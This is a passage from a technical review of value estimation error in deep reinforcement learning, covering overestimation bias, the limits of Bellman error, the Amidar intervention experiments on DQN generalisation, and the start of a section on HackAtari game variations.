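Suppose that in some state, action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 10, and either one ends the episode. The agent estimates 1 for A and 0 for B. It takes A and receives the reward it predicted, so its VEE is zero, but B would have given it 9 more. The estimate for B is 10 too low, but rollouts of the agent's own policy won't reveal this because the agent never takes B. An experimenter has to force that action to find the error. Further training may not help much, since the agent will try B only when it explores.

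Large errors, on the other hand, can be harmless. If we add 100 to both estimates, VEE rises from 0 to 100 and the agent still takes A. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a uniform shift doesn't affect exploration based on the values either. Once training is over, the added amount can even vary from state to state without changing the agent's choices, as long as it is the same for every action within a state. During training, such variation can do harm because one-step updates spread errors between states.

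We can see how VEE relates to behaviour by subtracting the optimal value and adding it back:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \left[\hat v(s) - v^*(s)\right] + \left[v^*(s) - v_\pi(s)\right]$$

The left bracket is the prediction minus the best return available from the state. The right bracket is the agent's shortfall from that best return, which is never negative. In the example with actions A and B, the brackets are −9 and +9, so they cancel. If the network had instead predicted 10, the left bracket would be zero and VEE would be +9, all of it due to the agent's bad choice. A positive VEE therefore doesn't show that the network mispredicted the best available return, because the prediction may be correct and the agent unable to obtain that return.

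VEE and return can combine in four ways. In the table, the best possible policy would collect 10 from the test state.

| | Agent collects 10 | Agent collects 1 |
|---|---|---|
| VEE is zero | Predicts 10: good behaviour and a correct forecast | Predicts 1: the agent correctly predicts its own failure |
| VEE is far from zero | Predicts 110, or 0: good behaviour and a bad forecast | Predicts 10: the agent fails and its forecast gives no sign of it |

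Only the agent that predicts 10 and collects 10 satisfies both the δ and the β condition. The two agents that collect 1 behave equally badly, but the one that predicts 10 is more dangerous if a person or another program monitors the estimates. A prediction of 1 where 10 is normal could be a cue to take over, whereas a prediction of 10 would be falsely reassuring. In the experiments by Witty and colleagues on the game Amidar, the agent's estimates in unfamiliar states were too high. An agent that predicts 0 and then collects 10 would instead cause a needless intervention.

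The bound limits how often a greedy agent can correctly predict its own failure. If the agent collects 1 where 10 was available, at least one of its estimates must be wrong, either for an action it rejected or in a later state. In a task that ends after one action, the error must be at least 4.5. In a long task with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.045 could be enough if it recurs at every step. This limit doesn't apply to a PPO agent, because its policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions.

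### Why estimates are often too high where data are thin

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much upward bias comes from taking the highest of several imperfect estimates. Suppose n actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent random error spread evenly between −ε and ε. An update based on the highest estimate is then too high on average by

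$$\gamma\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bias is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari joystick. It is smaller if one action is clearly better than the rest, and it vanishes if the errors are too small to change which action has the highest estimated value.

Small errors matter more on long routes, because discounting leaves little difference in value between neighbouring states. For a goal that pays 1 at the end of a 60-step route, with five actions available at each step, Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail once the error ε exceeds about 0.009. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal by going round an obstacle. With the learning method that worked best, the robot failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or more. With another method, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although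 the largest final reward was 1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on overestimation for errors from any source, random or not. If m actions have the same optimal value, and their estimates average to that value but have a mean squared error of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For five actions and C = 1, the bound is 0.5.

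An example in the same paper shows why this matters for unfamiliar states. It has states along a line and ten actions, all with the same true value in any given state. The researchers fitted a curve for each action to the exact values at a few sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere, and errors were larger where the sampled states were further apart. A more flexible type of curve passed through all of its sampled points but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimation there worse. Deep networks are also flexible, so a good fit to the training states is not evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

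More data reduces the bias, but slowly. Döring and colleagues analyse a choice between two sides, each of which leads to a further choice among several actions with normally distributed rewards. If one side has k actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ, and the agent has sampled each of them N times, its estimate for that side is too high by at least

$$\gamma\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{\pi N \log 2}}$$

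For ten actions, σ = 1 and N = 100, this is about 0.1, and halving it takes 400 samples of each action. If rewards vary more on the worse side, its estimate may be higher, and the agent will then choose that side.

In simple tasks, acting on an overestimate tends to correct it. The agent picks the action, gets less reward than it predicted, and lowers the estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback and shows that one-step updates can prevent it. Its example is a tree of seven states in which the agent starts at the root, goes left or right twice, and receives its reward at one of four end states. The agent visits the root in every episode but each end state less often, so its estimates for the end states improve more slowly. The network also can't fully separate some of the states, so updating one state's estimate can make another's worse. The agent updates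 the root's estimate using the estimates below it, so as long as those are wrong, visiting the root more often only reinforces the error.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network on a small task whose optimal values they could compute. For long stretches of training, the network's value errors tended to grow in the states that the policy visited most. They had given the algorithm every possible move in the task, so a lack of exploration did not cause these errors.

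The agent never acts in unfamiliar states, so it gets no feedback to correct its value estimates there. Those estimates can still change during training, because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a loop that this can cause. A reward raises the estimate for an action in one state, which also raises the estimate for the same action in the similar state that follows. The next update then uses this raised estimate in its target. If training keeps replaying a single move, the estimates rise to a finite limit that depends on the reward and the discount.

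The problem is most severe in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try out actions itself. According to *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimation errors tend to be larger for actions that are rare in the records, and these errors accumulate into overestimation as each update builds on earlier ones.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another, so an error in the first set is less likely to inflate the result. van Hasselt and colleagues adapted it to deep networks as Double DQN. The ordinary DQN overestimated values in all six Atari games they show, and in two extreme cases its score fell just as the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns it collected, and its training was more stable.

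In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN's second set of estimates is only a delayed copy of the first, so the two share many errors. The researchers therefore trained two sets of estimates, each learning from the other, which reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and improved play in 47.

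Reducing the error further didn't make the agents play better. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set of estimates its own network, overestimation fell so far that the agents often underestimated. These agents beat Double DQN's typical score by 23 percent, compared with 31 percent for agents whose two sets shared most of one network. Separating the training data as well lowered the estimates again, but the agents with two networks then played much worse. All these errors were measured in states from the agents' own episodes, so they don't show how accurate the estimates would be in unfamiliar states.

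A PPO critic doesn't have this bias, because its training targets are computed from what the policy did, without taking a maximum. Its VEE in an unfamiliar state will still be positive if the policy does badly there while the critic's output stays at its usual level.

### Why the Bellman error is a poor substitute

The Bellman error needs no rollouts, but it measures only whether neighbouring estimates agree with each other, and they can agree while all being wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues express this as an identity. Let Δ(s, a) be the value error, $\hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)$. The Bellman error is then

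$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Errors in the same direction largely cancel. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. If the estimates are instead off by 1 in random directions, the average size of the Bellman error is also about 1. The value errors differ by a factor of 100, but the Bellman error hardly distinguishes the two cases.

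Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average absolute Bellman error is C over the states and actions that the policy visits, the average absolute value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). For C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the average absolute value error lies between about 0.5 and 100.

These limits assume that we can check every relevant move. If some moves are missing, the value error can be arbitrarily large even when the Bellman error is zero. Suppose one state leads to a second and every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero. The data contain the move out of the first state but no move out of the second. With γ = 0.99, a network could assign a value of 99 to the first state and 100 to the second. The Bellman error on the recorded move is then 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, although the estimate for the first state is 99 too high. Any other pair of values in the same proportion would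 also give a Bellman error of zero. The Bellman error can also be large when the value error is zero. If the network correctly gives the first state a value of 0 but gives the second −100, the recorded move has a Bellman error of 99. Both problems arise because the data contain no move out of the second state, so the Bellman error is least informative about unfamiliar states, which matter most here.

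To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks to predict the returns of expert policies for five simulated robots. They compared three methods. Bellman residual minimisation directly reduces the mismatch between the two sides of each step and may adjust the estimate on either side. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the later estimate fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. A third method trains on complete returns. With a million moves recorded from the expert itself, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error but typically the highest value error.

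The contrast was much greater when the data came from a noisy version of the expert. These are the results for the humanoid robot at the lowest noise level, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Training method and data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation, expert data | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Residual minimisation, noisy data | 0.53 | 0.69 |
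| Fitted Q-evaluation, expert data | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, noisy data | 137.83 | 0.03 |

When the data changed from expert to noisy, the Bellman error of residual minimisation halved, but its value error grew more than tenfold. On the noisy data, fitted Q-evaluation had about 260 times the Bellman error of residual minimisation but predicted the returns far better.

When Fujimoto and colleagues compared networks trained by the same method and tested them on the policy's own states, networks with a lower Bellman error tended to have a lower value error. They attribute this to the networks being biased in similar ways. The Bellman error is therefore a reasonable way to follow one method's progress in familiar states, but a poor way to compare methods or to judge value estimates in unfamiliar states.

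One-step error also gives weak guarantees about behaviour. Singh and Yee note that the largest one-step error in any state, divided by 1 − γ, can replace the unknown ε in their bound. If that error is 0.1 and γ = 0.99, ε could be as high as 10, and the bound on the agent's loss becomes 2,000, which is uninformative in a task where the highest possible return is 100.

Random outcomes also make Bellman error hard to estimate from recorded data, a difficulty the experiments with robots avoided because nothing in them was random. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of either 0 or 2 with equal probability. An estimate of 1 is correct, so its Bellman error is zero, but each observed reward differs from the estimate by 1, so the average squared difference is 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the double-sampling problem. Separating the noise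 from the error requires two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which recorded data rarely include. An experimenter who can reset the simulator can get them, but could instead use the resets to run rollouts and measure the value error directly.

### What rarely visited states can cost

The bound 2δ/(1 − γ) treats every state alike, however rarely the agent enters it. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead weight errors by how often they matter. They consider an agent that sees only part of its environment and must act on its history, meaning the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Suppose it acts perfectly after every history that it met in training and arbitrarily after all others. Let w be the discounted share of time that it spends in histories it never met.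 If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, its loss is at most

$$\frac{w\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, a share of 0.1 percent permits a loss of 10. At 1 percent the permitted loss is 100, which is the highest possible return, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound is this severe because it allows for one wrong move ruining everything that follows, as driving off a cliff would.

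The share w depends on where the agent starts. An agent may spend almost no time in a state when it begins from its usual start, but most of its time there if an experimenter starts it nearby. Good performance in training therefore puts no useful limit on what the agent could lose from an unfamiliar start. To do well from such a start, the agent has to treat new situations as equivalent to ones it has learned to handle.

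Mustakim and Lehnert show how this can work in a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent looks for a goal on an endless grid and sees only whether its last move took it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It starts within three steps of the goal in training and up to 50 steps away in the tests. The researchers worked out the best action after each recent history that could arise from the training starting positions, and stored the results in a lookup table. In the tests, the agent used this table and moved at random whenever its recent history was missing from it.

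The agent's performance depended heavily on how much of its history it used. One or two recent steps gave it too little information about where the goal was, while four steps worked well. With more than four, it made more mistakes again, because longer histories are more specific and many that came up in the tests were missing from the table. More training from the same starting points would not have filled the gaps, because the researchers had already listed every history reachable from them. A neural network would not fail in quite this way, because it produces an output for any input, but that output may not be sensible.

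Grouping situations together can help an agent act well but make its value estimates worse, and Mustakim and Lehnert accept that their approach may sacrifice precise predictions. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a start 3 steps away is worth about 0.97 and a start 50 steps away about 0.61. An agent that treats the two starts as the same because they share the best move has one value estimate for both. If it learned that estimate near the goal, it will predict about 0.97 from the distant start, a VEE of +0.36, but still go straight to the goal.

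## Changing one thing in a game: the Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues applied both measures to agents trained to play Amidar, an Atari game. They made small changes to the starting state, such as removing an enemy or marking part of the board as already visited, and compared the reward the agents predicted with the reward they collected.

The experiments grew out of a failed attempt to explain an agent's moves by finding out what it would have done in slightly different circumstances, such as whether it would still have gone west if the enemy hadn't been there. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the attempt. David Jensen and Michael Littman worked on both that paper and the Amidar study. The researchers spent a week playing old video games and chose Amidar because existing algorithms played it well and its strategy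 seemed interesting. The trained agent looked clever. It would move towards an enemy and turn into a side street at the last possible moment. But its reactions to the altered situations followed no pattern. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to wonder whether the fault lay in the agent and not in their software.

### A game that an agent can learn by heart

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it covers each line segment. The board has 88 segments, and five enemies move along the same lines. An episode ends when the player touches an enemy.

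Nothing in the game is random. The player always starts in the same place, and the enemies follow fixed tracks at constant speed. An agent can therefore score well by learning one good route with the right timing, without learning what an enemy is. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it will play the same game every time. We can't tell from its score from the usual start whether it avoids enemies or follows a route that happens to miss them.

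Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a copy of Amidar that lets an experimenter edit the game's latent state, the facts from which it draws the screen. These include which segments exist, which of them the player has already covered, and where the player and the enemies are. Because the experimenter edits these facts and not the pixels, every altered screen shows a valid state. By default, the enemies follow a timetable that imitates the original game and doesn't depend on the player.

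### The agents

All the agents were DQNs with three improvements that were standard by 2018. Double Q-learning reduces overestimation, as described in the previous section. A dueling network separately estimates the value of the state and how much better or worse each action is than the others, then combines the estimates. Prioritised replay trains more often on the past moves whose values the network predicted least accurately.

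The baseline agent trained for about 50 million actions, by which time its reward had stopped rising. The researchers also tested variants that they hoped would generalise better:

- copies of the baseline saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions
- agents that took 30 or 50 random actions at the start of every training episode
- agents with smaller networks. One had half as many units in its fully connected layers, which turn visual features into values. Another had half as many channels in its convolutional layers, which extract those features from the screen. Another had one convolutional layer fewer.

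### Starting states from other players and random moves

The off-policy states came from three sources. For human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the researchers randomly picked 75 runs that lasted more than 1,000 steps. They took nine states from each, at steps 100, 200 and so on up to 900, which makes 675 states. For agent swaps, they took states at the same intervals from games played by five trained agents, and never tested an agent on its own states. For the third source, they let the tested agent play normally up to one of those steps, then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions before it regained control.

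The human starts come only from games where the person survived a long time, so they probably under-represent the trouble that weaker players get into. By step 900, a good player has also filled many segments, which leaves less reward to collect, so a low return from there doesn't necessarily mean the agent played badly.

### Five changes to the board

For the unreachable states, the researchers edited the board before play began. They also trained a benchmark agent under each kind of change. The last column gives the average TAR of these agents as a percentage of the baseline agent's TAR on the normal board.

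| Change | Size | Benchmark agent's TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Remove enemies | One to four, at random | 14% |
| Shift an enemy | One enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Add a line segment | One vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Fill segments | One to four that don't touch each other | 77% |
| Move the player | To a random free tile, at least one tile clear of any enemy | 90% |

Witty and colleagues chose these sizes to keep the board close to the original. A person who could play Amidar would probably not need to relearn anything.

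### Why change only one thing

A state from someone else's game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once. The player is in a different place, different segments are filled, and the enemies may be much nearer or further away than the agent is used to at that point in its route. If the agent then does badly, any of these differences could be the cause.

In Intervenidar, an experimenter can fill one segment of the usual starting state and leave everything else unchanged. The game is deterministic, and so is an agent that always takes its highest-valued action. Any difference between such an agent's runs from the usual and altered starts must therefore be due to the filled segment. Repeating this with randomly chosen segments gives the average effect of filling one.

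Knowing the cause of a failure in this sense doesn't explain how the failure came about. Suppose the agent does worse when an enemy is removed. It may have used that enemy as a cue for when to turn, or the missing enemy may have made the whole screen look unfamiliar to the network. The experiment shows that removing the enemy made the agent do worse, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

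The method also works less well for some of the five changes than for others. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) gives moving the player as its example of a "fat-hand" intervention, one that is meant to change a single thing but unintentionally changes others. Moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy and every unfilled segment, and its usual route no longer matches the timing of the enemies' movements. Filling a segment changes less, since the player and the enemies stay where they were, but it still creates a situation that never occurred in training, where a segment was only ever filled because the player had been there.

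### Rewards fell on boards that were no harder

In the study's opening example, filling one segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though the board was, if anything, closer to completion. That example is a single start chosen for illustration, but average reward also fell. The worst results came from filling segments and from moving the player. In both conditions, the agent mostly stood still, and an enemy often ended the episode before the agent had covered any segment.

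Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their Amidar agent also played significantly worse on average when they removed one enemy, and worse still when they removed more. They concluded that the agent had been using the enemies as a signal for how to act.

For two of the changes, the rules of the game nearly rule out the possibility that the agent did worse because the altered boards were harder. Suppose we record the baseline agent's moves in a normal game and replay them blindly on a board with some enemies missing. The remaining enemies move as they did before, so the player survives at least as long and covers the same segments. The best possible return is therefore at least as high as the agent's normal return, leaving aside any points the missing enemies might have been worth.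 On a board with up to four segments already filled, the same replay loses only the rewards for those segments. So when the agent collects a small fraction of its usual reward on one of these boards, it does worse than it would have by blindly repeating its moves from a normal game.

This also shows that one of the benchmarks is too low. The agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14 percent of the baseline's normal reward, while a blind replay would have earned about 100 percent. That benchmark reflects a failed training run and is a poor guide to how hard the board is. If the tested agent had collected 40 percent of its normal reward there, it would have scored almost three times the benchmark while still missing more than half of the available reward. The 77 percent for filled segments is probably too low as well, since a replay loses at most four rewards.

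The replay argument doesn't apply to the other changes. A shifted enemy might move onto the recorded route, and an added segment creates new junctions where a recorded move could turn the player off its path. For these changes and for a moved player, the benchmarks are the best available measure. They reached 74 to 94 percent of the baseline's normal reward, so good returns were possible there too.

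### The estimates stayed above the returns

On the normal board, the baseline agent's value errors were small and about as often negative as positive. In the off-policy and unreachable states, its estimates were always too high. The overestimates were larger in the unreachable states, where episodes were also shorter.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that agents trained with double Q-learning often overestimate value even in familiar states. This agent did not do so in the control condition, the normal board, so its overestimates elsewhere came from something about the unfamiliar states rather than from a general bias.

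The overestimation arises partly because every reward in this set-up is 0 or 1, so a return can't be negative. When an agent stands still and collects nothing, its return is 0, and its value estimate can't be too low unless the network outputs a negative number. Overestimation was therefore close to inevitable in the conditions where the agent hardly moved.

What the network got wrong is also less clear than it seems. The previous section split VEE into the error about the best available return and the agent's shortfall from that return. With a few segments filled, the best available return is about as high as usual, so a network that still predicts the usual return is roughly right about it. VEE is large because the agent fails to achieve that return. The mistake may then lie in the network's estimates for the actions it rejected.

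### Why the correlation between VEE and TAR proves little

Witty and colleagues report that VEE and TAR were very strongly anti-correlated across the experiments. They take this to mean that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge the value of a state.

Their evidence is a chart that divides each VEE bar by the TAR for the same condition. Dividing one quantity by another tends to produce a negative correlation between the result and the divisor, whatever the data, and this can be badly misleading. For example, an agent might collect a reward, without discounting, of 40 in a control condition and 30, 20 and 4 on three altered boards. The table shows three networks that make quite different predictions for these conditions.

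| | Control | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 40 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| **Network that always predicts 40** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| VEE divided by return | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 9 |
| **Network whose prediction falls half as far as the return** | 40 | 35 | 30 | 22 |
| VEE divided by return | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Network that is always 5 too high** | 45 | 35 | 25 | 9 |
| VEE divided by return | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

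The network that always predicts 40 gives the same value to good and hopeless situations, while the predictions of the network that is always 5 too high rise and fall exactly with the agent's actual return. Yet the correlation between return and divided VEE is −0.89 for all three networks.

This is no accident of the numbers. If a network's prediction is $\hat v = a + bG$, where G is the return and a and b are constants, then

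$$\frac{\hat v - G}{G} = \frac{a}{G} + b - 1$$

The correlation of this quantity with G is the same for every positive a and every b. But we want to know b, because it measures how far the prediction falls when the agent is about to do badly.

Leaving out the division helps only a little. The undivided VEE is $a - (1-b)G$, so its correlation with return is −1 for any b below 1, just as it is for a constant output. This holds even if the network captures 90 percent of every drop (b = 0.9). Dividing also creates a correlation for the network that is always 5 too high, whose undivided VEE is the same on every board and therefore unrelated to return.

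Witty and colleagues may still be right about their agent. It may have judged states badly for the same reasons that it acted badly. The correlation can't show this, but the slope of the estimates against the returns could. Although Witty and colleagues plot the two quantities separately over the course of individual games, they base their conclusion on the averages.

The simpler finding, that the agent predicted more than it got on the very boards where it failed, doesn't depend on the correlation.

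### Distance from the training states

Witty and colleagues also measured how far the activity of the network's last layer in the test states was from its activity in the training states. The distances were largest for filled segments and for a moved player, the two conditions in which the agent did worst. They interpreted this to mean that the agent did not "recognize" these states.

Measuring the distance inside the network makes more sense than comparing screens pixel by pixel. Druce, Harradon and Tittle point out that when two Amidar screens differ only in the player's position, the pixel difference is the same however far the player has moved. The distance between the network's features can differ for a short move and a long one.

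This result rests on a comparison of five conditions, and it could fail elsewhere. Witty and colleagues mention that a network can also do badly by confusing states that differ in important ways, in which case the distance would be small and the agent would still fail. But in this agent, if activity in the last layer, which feeds the value estimates, was unusual while the estimates stayed high, then the network contained a sign of a problem that its value estimates didn't reflect.

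### Which training choices helped

More random actions at the start of training episodes helped most. The agent trained with 50 random starting actions beat the baseline in every condition, and collected almost twice as much reward from human starts and on all five kinds of altered board. With a shifted enemy, it performed nearly as well as the benchmark agent trained on that change.

The gain from human starts could be due partly to familiarity, because 50 random moves can take an agent into states that people also reach. Familiarity can't explain the gain on the altered boards, because no sequence of moves leads to them. Weltevrede and colleagues later argued that training on a wider range of states can help even in unreachable ones, because it makes the network more likely to learn features that carry over. Still, twice a very low score is low, so this agent remained far from reliable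 where the baseline had collapsed.

Longer training raised the reward on the normal board, but copies saved earlier in training did slightly better on altered boards. Some of the smaller networks also generalised better than the full-sized one. Halving the fully connected layers helped most, and removing a convolutional layer helped mainly when the enemies had changed.

The researchers also tested whether agents that generalised well had learned more useful visual features. They froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps in a version of the game where the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents with more random starting actions, which had coped best with altered boards, had no consistent advantage after retraining. At least in this game, coping with a new state and learning a new task seem to depend on different properties of an agent.

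### Luck in training

The differences between these variants are hard to trust without knowing how much two agents trained the same way would differ. Witty and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each variant, so a small advantage for one network size could be due to the random seed.

Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of variation in Amidar and two other Atari games. For each of eight algorithms, they trained ten agents that differed only in incidental details such as the random seed. They took 30 states from an eleventh agent's play, made dozens of changes to each, and compared the actions the ten agents chose.

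Their score is 1 if all ten agents choose the same action. For deterministic agents, it equals $1 - H/\log_2 10$, where $H$ is the entropy of the ten choices in bits. An even split between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 1/3.32 = 0.70.

Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the DQN, performed best in Amidar, but its agents agreed only moderately on which actions to take. Some of the closest agreement was between agents that had barely trained and kept choosing the same default action. Avery and colleagues compared actions and not returns, so their results don't show how much TAR or VEE would vary between seeds. Still, one agent's behaviour on an altered board is weak evidence of what agents trained the same way with different seeds would do there. Small differences between Witty's variants therefore deserve little weight. An unlucky seed is a much less likely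 explanation for a tenfold collapse, especially since other Amidar agents from the same circle of researchers failed in similar ways.

### Other agents and other games

Atrey and colleagues trained an Amidar agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which, like PPO and unlike DQN, has a separate policy and critic. They then altered only the score displayed on the screen. In different runs, they repeatedly reset the number to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The displayed score has no influence on the game, so the best possible return stayed the same and no benchmark was needed. All four changes altered the agent's reward over its first 1,000 steps, typically because it died early. The agent played worse when the number jumped about, as it did with resets or random values. One hypothesis they had set out to test was that the agent had in effect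 built a lookup table from scores to moves.

Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) changed how the enemies moved, using *Toybox*, a set of rebuilt Atari games from the same laboratory. This is a harsher test because it alters the game's rules and not just its state. When they placed all the enemies close to an A2C agent, it at first seemed to cope, but it was using up its jumps, which let a player get past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every pattern of enemy movement except the one it had trained on. Tosch and colleagues concluded that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

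Agents other than DQNs therefore fail in this way too, but not all agents do. Tosch and colleagues also tested a PPO agent on Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle. They launched the ball at 72 angles, most of which had not been launch angles in training. The agent coped with most of them, though its scores varied a lot.

*Brittle AI* also reports tests of DQN and PPO agents in several other environments, including a simulated lunar lander and a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents trained in a single environment did poorly after even subtle changes to it. PPO did better than DQN in CoinRun and CartPole. In CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, PPO succeeded in 90 percent of new levels after training on 10,000, compared with 80 percent for DQN. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, PPO kept it up for the full 500 steps in 92 percent of tests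 with unusual starting positions, compared with 82 percent for DQN. These figures measure only performance, so they support the findings on TAR but have no bearing on those on VEE.

### The journal version and the question of replication

Witty and colleagues published the study in *Applied AI Letters* in November 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. In the new abstract, they add that their analyses focus on the deep Q-networks (DQNs) "that kicked off the modern era of deep ...", which makes the limits of the evidence clearer. As in the 2018 abstract, their main conclusion is that the results cast doubt on how far DQNs learn general representations.

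No independent group appears to have repeated the VEE measurements in Amidar. Druce, Harradon and Tittle used a measure with the same name, but their work belonged to the same research programme, and they defined it differently, as the sum of the absolute errors at every remaining step of the episode. This sum can be larger for the more accurate agent. An agent that is wrong by 10 at each step and dies after 20 steps has a total of 200, while one that is wrong by 0.5 at each step and survives for 1,000 steps has a total of 500.

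They showed this measure and the distance from the training states to people watching Amidar agents play. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw these explanations rated the system as more acceptable (4.02 out of 5 against 2.67). They also trusted it more (3.32 against 2.60), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. But they were only slightly better at predicting how well the agents would play. A display that makes people more willing to accept an agent without helping them foresee its failures could do more harm than good.

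Later researchers have also used the definitions. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen links a formal notion of overgeneralisation to the idea of performance in unreachable states.

The nearest independent parallel to the VEE result comes from simulated driving. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from recorded data and keeps its value estimates low for actions that the data don't support. They tested it at a roundabout with combinations of vehicles that had not occurred together in training. The agent's value estimates were similar for familiar and new combinations, which they took as a sign of memorising. They plotted the estimates next to the returns for both successful and failed runs,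 which shows directly whether the estimates changed; the Amidar correlation could not show this. The evidence is a single figure for one task, and the agent learned from recorded data rather than by trial and error.

Value estimates sometimes drop in unfamiliar states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) reports that SAC agents' critics predicted much lower values in states that other agents had reached than in states they had reached themselves, and even lower values where the agents went on to fail.

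## Making the game easier and comparing agents with people

An agent may collect little reward in an altered game because the altered game is harder. In the Amidar experiments, replaying recorded moves ruled this out for only two of the five changes. A more general way to rule it out is to make the game easier, check that people do at least as well as in the original, and see whether the agents do too.

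### One policy that is best in both games

Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that for any test of this kind, there must be a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Image recognition meets the equivalent requirement automatically, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat when its brightness changes. A reinforcement learning test can break the requirement without anyone noticing.

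Their example is a simulated robot whose inputs are the positions and velocities of its joints. If a tester changes the strength of gravity, the best movements change, but a single observation doesn't show that gravity is different. A network that receives only the current observation can't act optimally under both strengths, however well it is trained, so a low return may be due to a flaw in the test.

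The remedy is to give the policy the information it needs, such as the strength of gravity as an extra input or enough of its own history to work that strength out. The four frames that Atari agents usually see are enough to tell whether a car is moving. Weltevrede and colleagues' argument that a visible change of rules amounts to a change of state also assumes that the policy has the information it needs. This assumption matters here because many of the changes below alter how a game's objects behave, which Witty and colleagues would class as new rules.

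Meeting the requirement doesn't make an agent less likely to fail. Several policies may be equally good in the training game while only some of them stay good in the test, and the training reward doesn't favor those. The requirement also doesn't keep the difficulty constant. The same policy could be best in both games and still earn much less in one of them, so it also matters whether the change makes the game easier or harder.

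### HackAtari

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory as the game runs. The tool now offers more than 224 variations of more than 33 games, and most of the variations are simplifications. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) to test agents trained only on the original games. Their main comparison covers 17 games and 32 variations.

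They tested DQN and three of its variants. C51 predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, M-DQN adds a term that discourages overly predictable behaviour, and i-DQN learns several successive updates of its value estimates at once. They also tested PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines in parallel. Other agents used PPO but received information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Some of these received masks marking where the objects are, while others, including SCoBots, used a list of objects and their properties.

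Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, spread over three seeds. At each step, the game had a one-in-four chance of repeating the agent's previous action, so an agent couldn't succeed by replaying a memorised sequence of moves, as it could in the deterministic version of Amidar.

Their measure of performance change compares the agent with a player that acts at random:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{L_{\text{modified}} - L_{\text{original}}}{|L_{\text{original}}|}$$

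Here L is the agent's lead over the random player: its score minus the random player's in the same version of the game. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent has become no better than random play.

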